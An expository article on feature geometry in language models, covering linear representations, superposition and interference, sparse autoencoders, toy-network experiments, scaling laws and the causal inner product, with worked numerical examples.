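# Feature geometry in language models and whether the arrangement of features shapes behaviour

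## Features as directions, and what it would mean for their arrangement to matter

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), assigns each token a list of numbers, and passes these lists through a stack of layers, each of which adds something to them. It then uses the last token's list to compute a probability for every possible next token. A token's list at a given layer is its activation vector, and the space of all such vectors at that layer is the activation space, which has one dimension per number in the list. In Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, the activation space has 4,096 dimensions.

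Researchers who want to know what a model is computing look for features in this space. A feature is a property of the input or of the coming output that the model represents internally, such as that the text is in French or that a word is a month. Many features correspond to directions, and researchers can measure how these directions relate to one another. Some are nearly perpendicular and some cluster. Features in a few ordered families, such as the months or the number of characters in a line, lie on circles or helices.

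Features can affect what a model does even if their arrangement does not. For example, a "month" feature can change the next word without the angle between "month" and "Christmas" having any effect. Most of the evidence on whether arrangement matters comes from toy networks, which researchers train on simplified data to isolate one effect, and from open models with roughly 2 to 30 billion parameters. One study examined the internals of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from Anthropic.

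### The linear representation hypothesis

The idea that meanings correspond to directions goes back to word embeddings, an older technique that gives each word one fixed vector. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a result close to the vector for "queen", as if gender and royalty each had a direction. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) extended this idea to neural networks in general. They call a representation linear if every feature has a direction and the activation vector is the sum of those directions, each multiplied by the strength of its feature. The linear representation hypothesis is that language models mostly store features this way.

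Suppose a model has just read the last word of "Le magasin ferme en décembre". On the hypothesis, its activation vector **h** is roughly

$$\mathbf{h} \approx a_{\text{French}}\,\mathbf{w}_{\text{French}} + a_{\text{month}}\,\mathbf{w}_{\text{month}} + \dots$$

where each **w** is a feature direction and each *a* is the strength of that feature at that moment. In an English version of the sentence the French term would drop out and the month term would stay. Working out that a text is French may take a complicated computation over many tokens. The hypothesis concerns only the step from the features to the vector, which it takes to be a plain weighted sum.

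Features stored as directions are easy for a network to read, which is a practical reason to expect this format. A layer starts by taking weighted sums of its inputs, so a neuron in the next layer can read such a feature with a single dot product, which multiplies the activation and a direction entry by entry and adds up the results. The sum is the reading of the feature.

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, point out that the hypothesis has usually combined two claims: that each feature lies along a line, and that the model's state is a sparse sum of such features, with only a few active at once. They dispute the first claim. In the models they studied, for instance, the days of the week lie on a circle, which requires two dimensions. A curve or surface on which the values of one feature lie in order is called a representation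 manifold.

### Room for many directions

The usual measure of arrangement is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors. It equals their dot product divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular vectors and −1 for vectors that point in opposite directions. Two directions are near-orthogonal if their cosine similarity is close to but not exactly zero.

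Two random directions in a space of thousands of dimensions are almost always nearly perpendicular, whereas on a sheet of paper they often lie close together. One way to make a random vector in *d* dimensions is to toss a coin for each entry and set it to +1/√d or −1/√d. Two such vectors both have length 1, so their cosine similarity is their dot product, a sum of *d* terms that are each +1/d or −1/d. Most of these terms cancel, and the sum has a standard deviation of √d × 1/d, which is 1/√d. For *d* = 4,096 that is 1/64, or about 0.016, which corresponds to an angle of 89.1 degrees.

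At most 4,096 directions can be exactly perpendicular to one another in such a space, but many more can be nearly perpendicular. In *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) use the same coin-toss vectors in a short proof that *m* directions exist whose cosine similarities all stay below μ in size, as long as *m* is smaller than e raised to the power dμ²/4. With *d* = 4,096, this guarantees about 28,000 directions for μ = 0.1 and about 6 × 10¹⁷ for μ = 0.2.

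Random directions in these high-dimensional spaces usually have a cosine similarity near zero, so finding that two features are almost perpendicular is weak evidence that their arrangement isn't due to chance.

### Superposition and interference

Superposition means storing more features than there are dimensions, so their directions must overlap. Elhage and colleagues trained toy networks that do this. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026) adds the condition that each feature's value can still be recovered from the activation to within a small error.

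That error comes from the overlap. Let all feature directions have length 1, and read feature *j* by taking the dot product of its direction with the activation vector. The activation is a sum, so the reading splits into one term per feature. The term for *j* itself is its strength a_j, because a unit vector's dot product with itself is 1. Every other active feature *i* contributes its own strength times the cosine of the angle between the two directions:

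$$\mathbf{w}_j\cdot\mathbf{h} \;=\; a_j + \sum_{i\neq j} a_i\cos\theta_{ij}$$

The sum on the right is interference, the change in one feature's reading caused by other active features whose directions overlap with its own.

Suppose 100 other features are active at strength 1 and point in random directions. Each adds an error of around 1/64, positive or negative. Independent errors accumulate with the square root of their number, so the noise has a standard deviation of 10/64, or about 0.16. A feature at strength 1 will usually give a reading between 0.84 and 1.16, and a threshold at one half will separate present features from absent ones fairly well. If the noise is roughly bell-shaped, an absent feature will still cross the threshold about 7 times in 10,000, which gives about 45 false alarms among 65,000 features. With 1,000 features active, the noise reaches 0.49 and the threshold is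 close to useless. Superposition therefore depends on sparsity. Elhage and colleagues also stress the role of non-linear steps in the network, which can cut off small readings before they cause errors.

The calculation assumed that the errors have random signs. If all 100 cosines were +1/64, the interference would add up to 1.56, more than the signal. Whether a small overlap causes a problem therefore depends on which features are active together and whether their errors have the same sign. Garg and colleagues prove bounds that cover this worst case. If a network reads features with plain dot products, the number of dimensions has to grow roughly with the square of the number of active features. A non-linear decoder can work with roughly proportional growth.

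The formula simplifies by using the same direction to write a feature and to read it, but a network can use different directions. Interference then depends on the overlap between one feature's reading direction and another's writing direction. Garg and colleagues give the example of two features, "cat" and "happy", whose writing directions overlap heavily. If the direction that reads "cat" is perpendicular to the one that writes "happy", then "happy" does not interfere with the reading of "cat".

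Elhage and colleagues observed that if you multiply every word embedding by an invertible matrix, and multiply the weights that read the embeddings by its inverse, the model's outputs stay identical. But the angles between the embeddings change unless the matrix only rotates, reflects or uniformly rescales them. Real language models rescale their activations between layers, so the equivalence is not exact. Even so, the angle between two directions that a model writes to affects behaviour only in combination with the weights that read them.

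### Finding directions and intervening on them

A trained model comes without a list of its features. One way to get a direction is to collect activations from two contrasting sets of prompts and subtract the averages. To find directions in bulk, researchers train a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second, smaller network that rewrites activations as sums of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Miller, Draye and Schölkopf (2026), in *Superposition Without Interference?*, use a common version:

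$$\mathbf{z}=\text{TopK}(\mathbf{E}\mathbf{h}+\mathbf{b}_E),\qquad \hat{\mathbf{h}}=\mathbf{D}\mathbf{z}+\mathbf{b}_D$$

The encoder matrix **E** turns the activation into a list of coefficients (65,536 in this study). TopK keeps the K largest (here 20) and sets the others to zero. The decoder matrix **D** rebuilds the activation from the coefficients that were kept, and training pushes the rebuilt activation towards the original. Each column of **D** is a decoder vector, the direction that one coefficient adds to the rebuilt activation. People label a coefficient by looking at the texts that activate it most. For one coefficient in this study, those texts were problems about aquariums and fish tanks.

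In the terms used above, an SAE's encoder weights resemble reading directions and its decoder vectors resemble writing directions. Comparisons of SAE features by angle normally use the decoder vectors, which are estimates. Miller and colleagues note that SAEs trained on the same data from different random starting points often learn substantially different sets of features, and that a further SAE can break some features down into smaller ones.

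To test what a direction does, an experimenter has to change the activation along it while the model runs. Steering usually means adding a feature direction to the activation and watching the output. In *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models*, Kozlowski and Boutyline (2026) set the length of the added vector to 0.33 times that of the activation vector, because this shifted the model's answers without making them incoherent. The interference formula predicts that adding α units of feature *j* also changes the reading of any other feature *k* by α cos θ_jk. Adding 10 units therefore changes the other reading by 0.16 if the cosine is 0.016, and by 3 if it is 0.3.

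Ablation removes a direction or a whole subspace to see what the model loses. To ablate a single direction, the experimenter subtracts the activation's component along it, which sets the reading to zero. Features that overlap with the direction also lose part of their reading, so a drop in performance may not come entirely from the targeted feature.

Patching copies part of an activation from one run or model into another. In *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026) patched from a fine-tuned model into the original. For each prompt, they replaced the original's coordinates in a few chosen planes with the fine-tuned model's and left the rest of the activation unchanged. As a control, they also patched a random subspace of the same size, to measure how much of an effect comes from disturbing the activation at all.

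### Three claims that are easy to run together

Reports of feature geometry tend to mix three claims that need different evidence.

The weakest claim is that a feature affects the output. Researchers can establish this by steering or ablation. For example, they can push the model's activations along the "French" direction, see whether it switches to French, and check that a push of equal size in a random direction does nothing similar. A successful steering experiment shows only that the feature affects the output. Because it involves a single direction, it doesn't test whether the angles to other directions matter.

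A stronger claim is that the arrangement of features predicts the effects of intervening on them. Testing this requires measuring the angles beforehand, intervening on one feature at a time, and checking over many pairs whether the side effects grow with the cosine similarity. Kozlowski and Boutyline ran such a test on 32 pairs of opposites such as soft–hard and beautiful–ugly. A good correlation would make geometry useful for forecasting the side effects of steering, but it would not show that the angle causes them. If steering a word towards "beautiful" also makes the model call it "soft", the overlap of the two directions might be responsible, but later layers might equally have learned from human writing that beautiful things are often soft. Those layers would then link the two even if the directions were perpendicular. The same writing could also have produced the overlap, in which case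 the angle could predict the side effect without causing it.

The strongest claim is that changing the arrangement of features changes behaviour. Testing it requires moving features relative to one another while leaving their content alone. Each feature should respond to the same inputs as before, at the same strength, and later layers should still be able to read it. This last condition makes the experiment hard. Rotating only the "month" direction leaves the downstream weights aligned with the old direction, so they pick up only part of the feature. The model may then do worse at months because it has lost some of the feature, which would show only that the feature matters.

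Miller and colleagues came fairly close to the required design. They trained four SAEs, each with a different penalty on the overlap between decoder vectors, starting from zero. They inserted each SAE into a copy of Gemma 2 2B (a small open model from Google) and fine-tuned the copy to work with it. Then they replaced the feature for one man's name in a maths problem with the feature for another's. The new name appeared in the answer 62.2% of the time with no penalty and 74.9% with the strongest. All four copies went through the same training steps, which makes this a better comparison than most. But training can change what a feature responds to as well as its direction. The results were also inconsistent. A measure of how much of the original wording survived the swap got worse under the two weaker penalties and improved only under the strongest.

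Todd and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B only to bring one internal arrangement closer to an ideal shape. The model's answers improved, even though it wasn't trained on them. Patching the improved arrangement alone into the original model had almost no effect, so the fine-tuning had also changed something besides the arrangement.

### Is overlap a cost or a kind of knowledge?

Researchers have opposing expectations for these experiments. In the view of Elhage and colleagues, overlap lets a network represent more features than it has dimensions but adds some noise. The noise stays small because features are sparse, and non-linear steps can filter much of it out. On this account, a smaller network is a noisy imitation of a larger one in which every feature would have its own dimension. The overlaps carry no information, and the best arrangement is the one that keeps them harmless.

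The other view is much older. In *Distributed Representations*, Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986) noted that perpendicular patterns would prevent interference altogether, but thought this undesirable because it would also remove automatic generalisation. In their example, a network learns that chimpanzees like onions. If its pattern for gorillas resembles its pattern for chimpanzees, it will also raise its estimate that gorillas like onions, without any training on gorillas.

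In the simplest case, this generalisation follows the same arithmetic as interference. Suppose one output unit stands for "likes onions", and training adds a small multiple η of the chimpanzee pattern **c** to the weights that feed it. The unit's response to the gorilla pattern **g** then rises by η times the dot product of **c** and **g**, which for unit-length patterns is η times the cosine of the angle between them. But this generalisation happens while a model learns, whereas interference disturbs readings while it runs. Hinton and colleagues reserve the word "interference" for harmful transfer between unrelated items. They also recognised that similarity alone is not enough. A network that later learns that gibbons and orangutans dislike onions should treat chimpanzees as the exception, and for this the ape patterns need an identical shared part plus a part that distinguishes each species.

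Kozlowski and Boutyline apply this older view to current language models. They argue that models use the alignment of features to encode relations and share information, rather than keeping important features perpendicular.

If overlap is only harmful, it should occur mainly between features that seldom occur together, where it does the least damage, and pulling features apart should be harmless wherever there is room. If it instead carries meaning, related features should overlap, and pulling them apart should make the model generalise less well.

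Both could be true of different features in the same model. Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Superposition*, distinguish two kinds of interference. Incidental interference is between features that can share dimensions because they almost never appear in the same text, such as "marine biology" and "abstract algebra". Structural interference is between features that share a subspace because they are related, such as the days of the week. Prieto and colleagues argue that interference can also help a network when related features are active together. "December" and "Christmas" often appear together, so if their directions overlap, an active "December" adds to the reading of "Christmas" in texts where "Christmas" is likely to be present anyway.

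## Small networks that store more features than they have dimensions

Researchers can test both views of overlap in networks small enough to draw. They choose the features, decide how often each one occurs, train the network, and then read the arrangement off the weights.

### The toy autoencoder

Elhage and colleagues used an autoencoder, a network that has to reproduce its own input after squeezing it through a narrow middle layer. The input **x** is a list of *n* feature strengths. A matrix **W** turns it into an activation vector **h** with only *m* entries, where *m* is smaller than *n*, and the network then rebuilds the list from **h**:

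$$\mathbf{h}=\mathbf{W}\mathbf{x},\qquad \mathbf{x}'=\text{ReLU}(\mathbf{W}^{\top}\mathbf{h}+\mathbf{b})$$

Column *i* of **W** is the direction **w**_i along which the network writes feature *i*, and the same column reads it back. The ReLU (rectified linear unit) leaves positive numbers alone and replaces negative ones with zero. The bias **b** adds a fixed amount to each reading just before that step. For a single feature this gives

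$$x'_i=\text{ReLU}\Big(\lVert\mathbf{w}_i\rVert^2x_i+\sum_{j\neq i}(\mathbf{w}_i\cdot\mathbf{w}_j)\,x_j+b_i\Big)$$

This is the earlier interference formula with a bias and a ReLU added, and with vectors that may have any length.

The training data are synthetic. Each feature is zero with probability *S*, the sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. Each feature also has an importance *I*_i, which stands for how useful it would be in a real task. Training reduces the loss, which is the squared error weighted by importance, Σ *I*_i(x_i − x′_i)², summed over the inputs.

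Without the ReLU, the network never gains by storing more than *m* features. Elhage and colleagues show that its loss then behaves like

$$\sum_i I_i\,(1-\lVert\mathbf{w}_i\rVert^2)^2+\sum_{i\neq j}I_j\,(\mathbf{w}_j\cdot\mathbf{w}_i)^2$$

The first sum shrinks as more vectors reach length 1. The second grows with any overlap between two vectors, whether positive or negative. The best solution gives the *m* most important features perpendicular directions and drops the rest. This is close to principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps the few directions along which the data vary most.

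The ReLU removes the interference from one kind of overlap. Two features can share a single dimension if one is written as +1 and the other as −1. If only the first is active, at 0.7, the two readings are 0.7 and −0.7, and the ReLU turns the second into the correct answer, zero. The scheme fails only when both features are active, and at equal strength they cancel completely. If each feature occurs independently in 5% of inputs, both occur together in 0.25% of inputs and exactly one occurs in 9.5%, so the failure is rare. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey of the field, that as the two features become sparser, a ReLU decoder recovers nearly all the variance of both, while the best linear decoder recovers at most half.

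Elhage and colleagues trained networks on this two-feature problem while varying the sparsity and the importance of the second feature. Depending on these settings, the network ignored the second feature, stored it in the only dimension instead of the first, or stored both in opposite directions. The boundaries between these outcomes were sharp. In networks with 20 features and five dimensions, dense data produced the linear solution. As the data became sparser, the less important features were the first to form opposite pairs, and eventually all the features overlapped.

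To look at the arrangements themselves, the researchers gave 400 features equal importance and equal sparsity and trained networks with 30 dimensions. They measured what share of a dimension each feature had:

$$D_i=\frac{\lVert\mathbf{w}_i\rVert^2}{\sum_j(\hat{\mathbf{w}}_i\cdot\mathbf{w}_j)^2}$$

Here **ŵ**_i is **w**_i rescaled to length 1, and the sum includes the feature itself. A feature with a dimension to itself scores 1. Each member of an opposite pair scores 1/(1 + 1), or one half. The scores clustered at a few such fractions, each matching a shape: 3/4 for a tetrahedron (four features in three dimensions), 2/3 for a triangle, 1/2 for an opposite pair, 2/5 for a pentagon and 3/8 for a square antiprism (a cube with one face twisted). The shapes occupied perpendicular subspaces, so a feature interfered only with the others in its own shape.

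The features' regular arrangement resembles a solution to the Thomson problem, in which electrons on a sphere spread out to minimise their mutual repulsion. Elhage and colleagues thought the pattern almost too elegant and suspected that it was partly specific to their toy network. It also depends on all features being alike and independent.

### The pentagon by hand

In a plane, four directions can avoid positive overlap if they form two opposite pairs at right angles to each other. With a fifth direction, at least two must overlap positively, and the ReLU alone does not remove that overlap.

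Suppose five features are represented by unit vectors spaced 72 degrees apart in a plane. Each vector has a cosine of 0.309 with its two neighbours and −0.809 with the other two. If only the first feature is active, at strength 1, the dot products with the five vectors are, in order, 1, 0.309, −0.809, −0.809 and 0.309. The ReLU sets the two negative values to zero but leaves the neighbours at 0.309, even though those features are inactive.

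A bias of −0.309 removes these false readings, but it also lowers the true one to 0.691. The network can compensate by lengthening its vectors. If their squared length is 1.447 and the bias is −0.447, a feature active at full strength reads 1.447 − 0.447 = 1 and its neighbours read 0.309 × 1.447 − 0.447 = 0. Weaker features still read too low. A feature at strength 0.5 reads 0.276, and any feature weaker than 0.309 reads 0.

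Averaging over all strengths between 0 and 1, with one feature active at a time, gives the total squared error of each choice:

| Squared length | Bias | Output for a feature at 1 | Output for a feature at 0.5 | False reading of each neighbour at 1 | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.309 | 0.064 |
| 1 | −0.309 | 0.691 | 0.191 | 0 | 0.076 |
| 1.447 | −0.447 | 1 | 0.276 | 0 | 0.032 |
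| 1.37 | −0.29 | 1.08 | 0.395 | 0.133 | 0.016 |

The last row is close to the best possible for a regular pentagon. It allows a little false reading but does less damage to the weak signals. Elhage and colleagues saw the same kind of adjustment in their trained networks, which had slightly negative biases and vectors that lay off the unit circle.

An alternative to the pentagon is to store four features as two opposite pairs and drop the fifth. If only one feature is active at a time, the network recovers those four perfectly. The dropped feature is active a fifth of the time, with an average error of 1/3, so the overall error is 0.067. Without a bias or longer vectors, the pentagon's error is only slightly lower, at 0.064. Nearly all of the pentagon's advantage comes from those two changes, so its angles help only with the right readout.

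Elhage and colleagues compared the two arrangements by making one of the five features gradually rarer. At first the pentagon stretched, and the other four vectors moved towards the rare one. Once it was about 2.5 times rarer than the others, two opposite pairs gave the lower loss and the rare feature dropped out. Training often got stuck in the worse arrangement near this point. This let the researchers plot the loss of both shapes on the same data and watch the curves cross. (The overlaps have another cost: the toy networks became more than three times as vulnerable to small adversarial changes in the input as superposition formed.)

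### Features that occur together

Real features are correlated. A photograph with fur probably also has ears and eyes. To imitate this, Elhage and colleagues made sets of features that were always active or inactive together, but drew each feature's strength separately.

The trained networks placed two features at right angles in a plane when the two always occurred together, in an experiment with two such pairs. Pointing two features in opposite directions lets them share a dimension, but this works well only if they rarely occur together. If they always do, any overlap interferes with reading them every time. When the members of a pair never occurred together, the networks pointed them in opposite directions. In a larger network with ten dimensions and two sets of ten correlated features, the features within each set were nearly perpendicular to one another, and the overlap was between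 the sets.

When the researchers put three correlated pairs into a plane, there was no longer room for right angles within each pair, so the six vectors formed a hexagon with the members of each pair side by side. The positive overlap between neighbours causes error, but in a sensible direction, because it raises the reading of a feature that is present.

As pairs of correlated features became active more often, the network began to merge the two features in a pair, storing only their sum along a single direction. Features at 0.9 and 0.3 would then both come back as 0.6. None of the three pairs merged when each was active in less than about 5% of inputs, and all three merged above about 25%.

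The 2022 experiments already included an arrangement in which related features lie close together. Elhage and colleagues treated it as a fallback for when the network was short of space.

### Overlap that helps

Prieto and colleagues trained the same kind of autoencoder on real text. They discarded common function words, such as prepositions, and kept the 10,000 most frequent remaining words in WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They then cut the text into blocks of 20 lines or paragraphs and recorded which of the 10,000 words each block contained. Each input is a list of 10,000 zeros and ones, and the training set has about 1.6 million of these lists. The lists discard word order but preserve how often words occur together in real writing.

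Overlap can help when two features are correlated. Suppose two words always occur together, and give both the same vector, with a squared length of one half. When both words are present, each reading gets 0.5 from its own signal and 0.5 from the other's interference, for a total of exactly 1. When both are absent, both readings are 0. One dimension therefore stores two features with no error, even without a ReLU. This works because words in this data are either present or absent, so the two never differ in strength.

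Real words co-occur less strictly, but the same arithmetic extends to large groups. If the word lists varied along only *m* independent directions, a linear network with *m* dimensions could reconstruct them perfectly. In that case the interference on word *i* would be exactly

$$\sum_{j\neq i}(\mathbf{w}_i\cdot\mathbf{w}_j)\,x_j=(1-\lVert\mathbf{w}_i\rVert^2)\,x_i$$

A word's own short vector supplies part of its signal, and the other words supply the rest. This treats strengths as deviations from their averages, which the bias accounts for. Text meets the condition only approximately, since a modest number of directions captures much of the variation and the remainder still acts as noise.

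Weight decay, a penalty on the sum of squared weights, favours this shared solution. A network that filters out interference needs a vector of roughly length 1 for every word it stores, so the squared lengths add up to about the number of words. In the shared solution they add up to *m*, the number of dimensions. For 10,000 words in 1,000 dimensions, the total is 1,000, or 0.1 per word on average. About a tenth of a typical word's reading would then come from the word itself and the rest from its context.

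How well the network reconstructs "Beatles" depends on the words around it. When Prieto and colleagues gave the network "Beatles" as its only input, it hardly reconstructed the word. On ordinary text it explained more than half of the word's variance, and interference improved the reconstruction in 81% of the validation samples containing "Beatles". For "Christmas", a more common word, the network's output was 0.2 when the word appeared alone and closer to 1 when words like "December" appeared with it. The weights were the same in both conditions, so the difference comes from the overlaps with the context words, combined with the bias.

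Because the reading for "Beatles" depends on context, other words about the band can raise it through their overlaps even when "Beatles" is absent. A negative bias and the ReLU remove most of these false positives, but they also remove part of the true signal, as in the pentagon, when the word appears in an unusual context.

The same arithmetic produces clusters. Words that occur in the same contexts benefit from the same neighbours, so their vectors end up pointing in similar directions. Prieto and colleagues found groups such as sports terms and proper names in a network with 200 dimensions. The groups were weaker with 800 dimensions, where less sharing was needed, and returned when the researchers added weight decay. The evidence is mostly visual and comes from UMAP, a method that flattens many dimensions into a plane while keeping neighbours together as far as possible. Such maps can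 make groups look more separate than they are.

Features must co-occur in a particular pattern to form a circle. In WikiText, "January" appears more often with "December" and "February" than with "August", and the other months also appear more often with their neighbours. When the correlation between two items depends only on how far apart they are round a cycle, the strongest directions of variation are usually a sine and a cosine of the position in the cycle. Plotting each month by these two numbers gives a circle. The months' vectors in a trained network with 1,000 dimensions had this shape, and a linear decoder could recover the months, explaining 98% of their variance. "Christmas" pointed towards the months it occurs with. A text that mentions every month doesn't produce a false "Christmas", because contributions from all round the circle nearly cancel.

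Whether such a circle survives depends on how many dimensions the network has. In a synthetic version with 12 month-like features, the ReLU network arranged them in a circle when it had fewer than six dimensions and in opposite pairs when it had between six and ten. At 12 dimensions, every feature had its own direction, perpendicular to the others. In the networks trained on Wikipedia, the month structure disappeared at a smaller size than an ordered arrangement of Roman numerals did. A circle in these networks is therefore partly a sign of compression, and a larger network trained on the same data may lack it.

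Prieto and colleagues correct the 2022 account's idea that interference is something for the arrangement of features to minimise and the ReLU to filter, but they keep its definition of superposition and agree that filtering is needed. In one network with 800 dimensions, a linear decoder was enough for the 522 most frequent words, while 4,073 others needed a non-linear one. Prieto and colleagues also explain why the earlier correlated pairs merged. Every principal component of that synthetic data carried substantial variance, so a network short of dimensions had to put both members of a pair at the same point. Real words are partially correlated with many others, so "January" and "February" stay close together but distinct.

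A feature can have a meaningful position even when the network can't recover it well. Even words with less than 30% of their variance explained fell into sensible clusters. In a network with 200 dimensions, terms from medicine, astronomy and chemistry formed separate groups, although the network reconstructed many of the words poorly. It had in effect stored each word's topic but lost much of the information needed to identify the word.

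Circles can also form without any co-occurrence. Prieto and colleagues trained a network to add two numbers and keep the remainder after division by 113, with every pair of numbers appearing only once. The network represented each number by sines and cosines, which trace out circles. Keeping only those directions and removing the rest left 94% accuracy, while removing them left 3%. In this case the network uses the coordinates themselves for its calculation, and nothing needs to overlap. So the same shape has two possible origins, and finding a circle in a larger model does not settle which of them applies. (The months and weekdays in real language models come up below.)

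### Superposition and the size of a model

Interference may also help explain why larger language models predict text better. Their loss falls with size along a fairly regular curve called a scaling law. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) used the toy autoencoder to study the part of this improvement that comes from width, the number of dimensions *m*.

They gave the features unequal frequencies and used weight decay to control the amount of superposition. Ordinary weight decay shrank the vectors of rare features to nothing, leaving only the common ones, with little overlap. Negative weight decay made the vectors grow, and the network then represented all the features with heavy overlap. Prieto and colleagues found that weight decay encourages shared directions. The apparent conflict probably comes from differences in the data. Words that occur together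 can share a direction, which lets the network use shorter vectors. When features are independent, the network can't shorten its vectors this way, and dropping the rare features does so with the smallest increase in error.

With little superposition, the loss comes mainly from features the network leaves out. Suppose the *i*-th most common feature has a frequency proportional to 1/i^α, with α above 1, and the network stores the first *m*. The frequencies of the remaining features sum to a total proportional to 1/m^(α−1), so the improvement from extra width depends on the data. For α = 1.5, doubling the width lowers the loss by 29%.

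With strong superposition, the loss was close to proportional to 1/*m* for several different frequency distributions, so doubling the width *m* roughly halved it. Liu and colleagues explain that the cosine between random directions is typically about 1/√*m*, which makes the mean squared cosine 1/*m*, and the squared error from interference scales the same way.

A careful arrangement does only slightly better than a random one by this measure. The mean squared cosine of *n* unit vectors in *m* dimensions cannot be lower than (n − m)/(m(n − 1)). The triangle and the tetrahedron reach this limit exactly, with squared cosines of 1/4 and 1/9, but for 50,000 features in 4,096 dimensions the limit is only 8% below the random value. When features are independent and similar in frequency, average interference therefore depends far more on the number of dimensions than on where each vector points.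 The gains that Prieto and colleagues found come from matching the overlaps between vectors to the correlations between features, which this average does not measure.

The 1/*m* rule also breaks down within the toy network if a few features are far more common than the rest. The vectors then no longer spread evenly, and the loss depends on the frequencies again. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026), which generalises the theory, likewise finds that the representation adapts to uneven frequencies and that the loss falls as the frequencies become more uneven.

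Liu and colleagues treated each token as a feature in four families of real language models (OPT, Qwen, GPT-2 and Pythia). Across four text collections, the loss scaled as width to the power −0.91 ± 0.04. Token frequencies roughly follow a power law with α = 1, and at that value the formula for weak superposition predicts almost no improvement from width. The measured exponent is much closer to the prediction for strong superposition. Wider models are usually also deeper, so a later fit separated the two effects and gave exponents of 0.98 for width and 1.15 for the number of layers. *Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) also found the Pythia losses consistent with an inverse dependence on width and depth. It isolated the width term by subtracting a fitted depth term and a fitted constant, so the agreement depends partly on the assumed formula.

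An exponent near 1 doesn't show that superposition is the cause. Liu and colleagues mention another theory that predicts the same exponent, in which many neurons work on one task and their independent errors average out. That theory assumes the network has more neurons than it needs, while superposition assumes it has too few. The comparison with language models is also limited, because the toy network has no transformer layers and reproduces its input instead of predicting the next token. No one rearranged the features of a language model and measured its loss.

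### Full control, with the features given in advance

The strongest of the three claims, that changing the arrangement changes behaviour, is true almost by construction in the toy autoencoder. The output depends on **W** only through the lengths of the vectors and the dot products between them. Changing the angle between two vectors changes a reading before the ReLU whenever either feature is active. Researchers can therefore calculate how each overlap affects the loss and compare a pentagon with two opposite pairs on identical data.

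This control depends on knowing the features. Elhage and colleagues invented theirs, Prieto and colleagues used words, and Liu and colleagues used invented features and then tokens. In a language model, researchers have to estimate the feature directions before they can tell which features overlap. The toy network also must use the same vector to write and read each feature, a restriction language models do not have.

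## Word categories at right angles, and the test against random directions

Feature directions are easiest to find at a language model's last step, because the output weights contain one vector for every token in the vocabulary. To score a candidate next token, the model takes the dot product of its final activation vector **h** with that token's vector **u**, the unembedding vector. It then turns the scores into probabilities:

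$$P(y\mid\mathbf{h})=\frac{\exp(\mathbf{h}\cdot\mathbf{u}_y)}{\sum_{y'}\exp(\mathbf{h}\cdot\mathbf{u}_{y'})}$$

The log-odds of "queen" against "king" are **h** · (**u**_queen − **u**_king), so the difference between the two unembedding vectors is the direction for "female rather than male" in this pair. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, measured such differences for many pairs of words. To compare two differences, they first had to define the angle between them.

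### The same model with different angles

The change of basis that Elhage and colleagues described for word embeddings also works at the output layer. Suppose a model has only two dimensions and four words, with these unembedding vectors:

| Word | Original basis | New basis |
|---|---|---|
| king | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| queen | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| roi | (1, 1) | (0, 1) |
| reine | (2, 1) | (1, 1) |

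In the original basis, going from male to female adds (1, 0) in either language, and going from English to French adds (1, 1) for either sex. These directions are 45 degrees apart. The new basis replaces each vector (x, y) with (x − y, y), which turns the two directions into (1, 0) and (0, 1), at 90 degrees.

The model behaves identically in both bases if an activation of (p, q) in the original basis becomes (p, p + q) in the new one. For example, an activation of (2, 3) gives the four words scores of 0, 2, 5 and 7 in the original basis. In the new basis it becomes (2, 5), which gives the same scores. The training objective depends on the vectors only through the probabilities, so it has the same value in both bases.

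*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) argues that the linear representation hypothesis is a family of hypotheses that differ in which representations they treat as the same. If any invertible change of basis is allowed, angles have no fixed meaning until someone chooses how to measure them.

### The causal inner product

An inner product is a rule, such as the dot product, that turns two vectors into a number and can be used to calculate lengths and angles. Park and colleagues call two features "causally separable" if they can vary freely. Language and sex are causally separable, since all four combinations exist in the table. English–French and English–Russian are not, because choosing French rules out Russian. In place of the dot product, Park and colleagues look for an inner product that makes causally separable features perpendicular, which they call a causal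 inner product.

To find one, they assume that if you draw a token at random from the vocabulary, learning that it is French tells you almost nothing about whether it refers to a woman. Readings of separable features should then be uncorrelated across the vocabulary. This leads to the formula

$$\langle\mathbf{u},\mathbf{v}\rangle_C=\mathbf{u}^{\top}\boldsymbol{\Sigma}^{-1}\mathbf{v}$$

where **Σ** is the covariance matrix of the unembedding vectors, which records how their entries vary across the vocabulary. Its inverse shrinks directions along which tokens vary a lot and stretches those along which they vary little. Multiplying every vector by **Σ**^(−1/2) and then taking ordinary dot products gives the same result. This step is called whitening, and it leaves the vocabulary equally spread in every direction.

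For the four words in the original basis,

$$\boldsymbol{\Sigma}=\begin{pmatrix}0.5&0.25\\0.25&0.25\end{pmatrix},\qquad \boldsymbol{\Sigma}^{-1}=\begin{pmatrix}4&-4\\-4&8\end{pmatrix}$$

The causal inner product of (1, 0) and (1, 1) is 4 − 4 = 0, so the two directions are now perpendicular. The result is also 0 in the new basis, because the covariance changes along with the vectors. The formula therefore gives the same angles in any basis. Other rules would also meet the requirement, because one free number per dimension remains. Park and colleagues say they have no principle for choosing among the options, so they took the simplest.

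Multiplying a reading direction by **Σ**⁻¹ also gives the steering direction. For male–female, the result is proportional to (1, −1). Adding (1, −1) to an activation raises the score of "queen" over "king" by 1 and leaves "roi" and "king" with equal scores. Adding the reading direction, (1, 0), would raise both "queen" and "roi".

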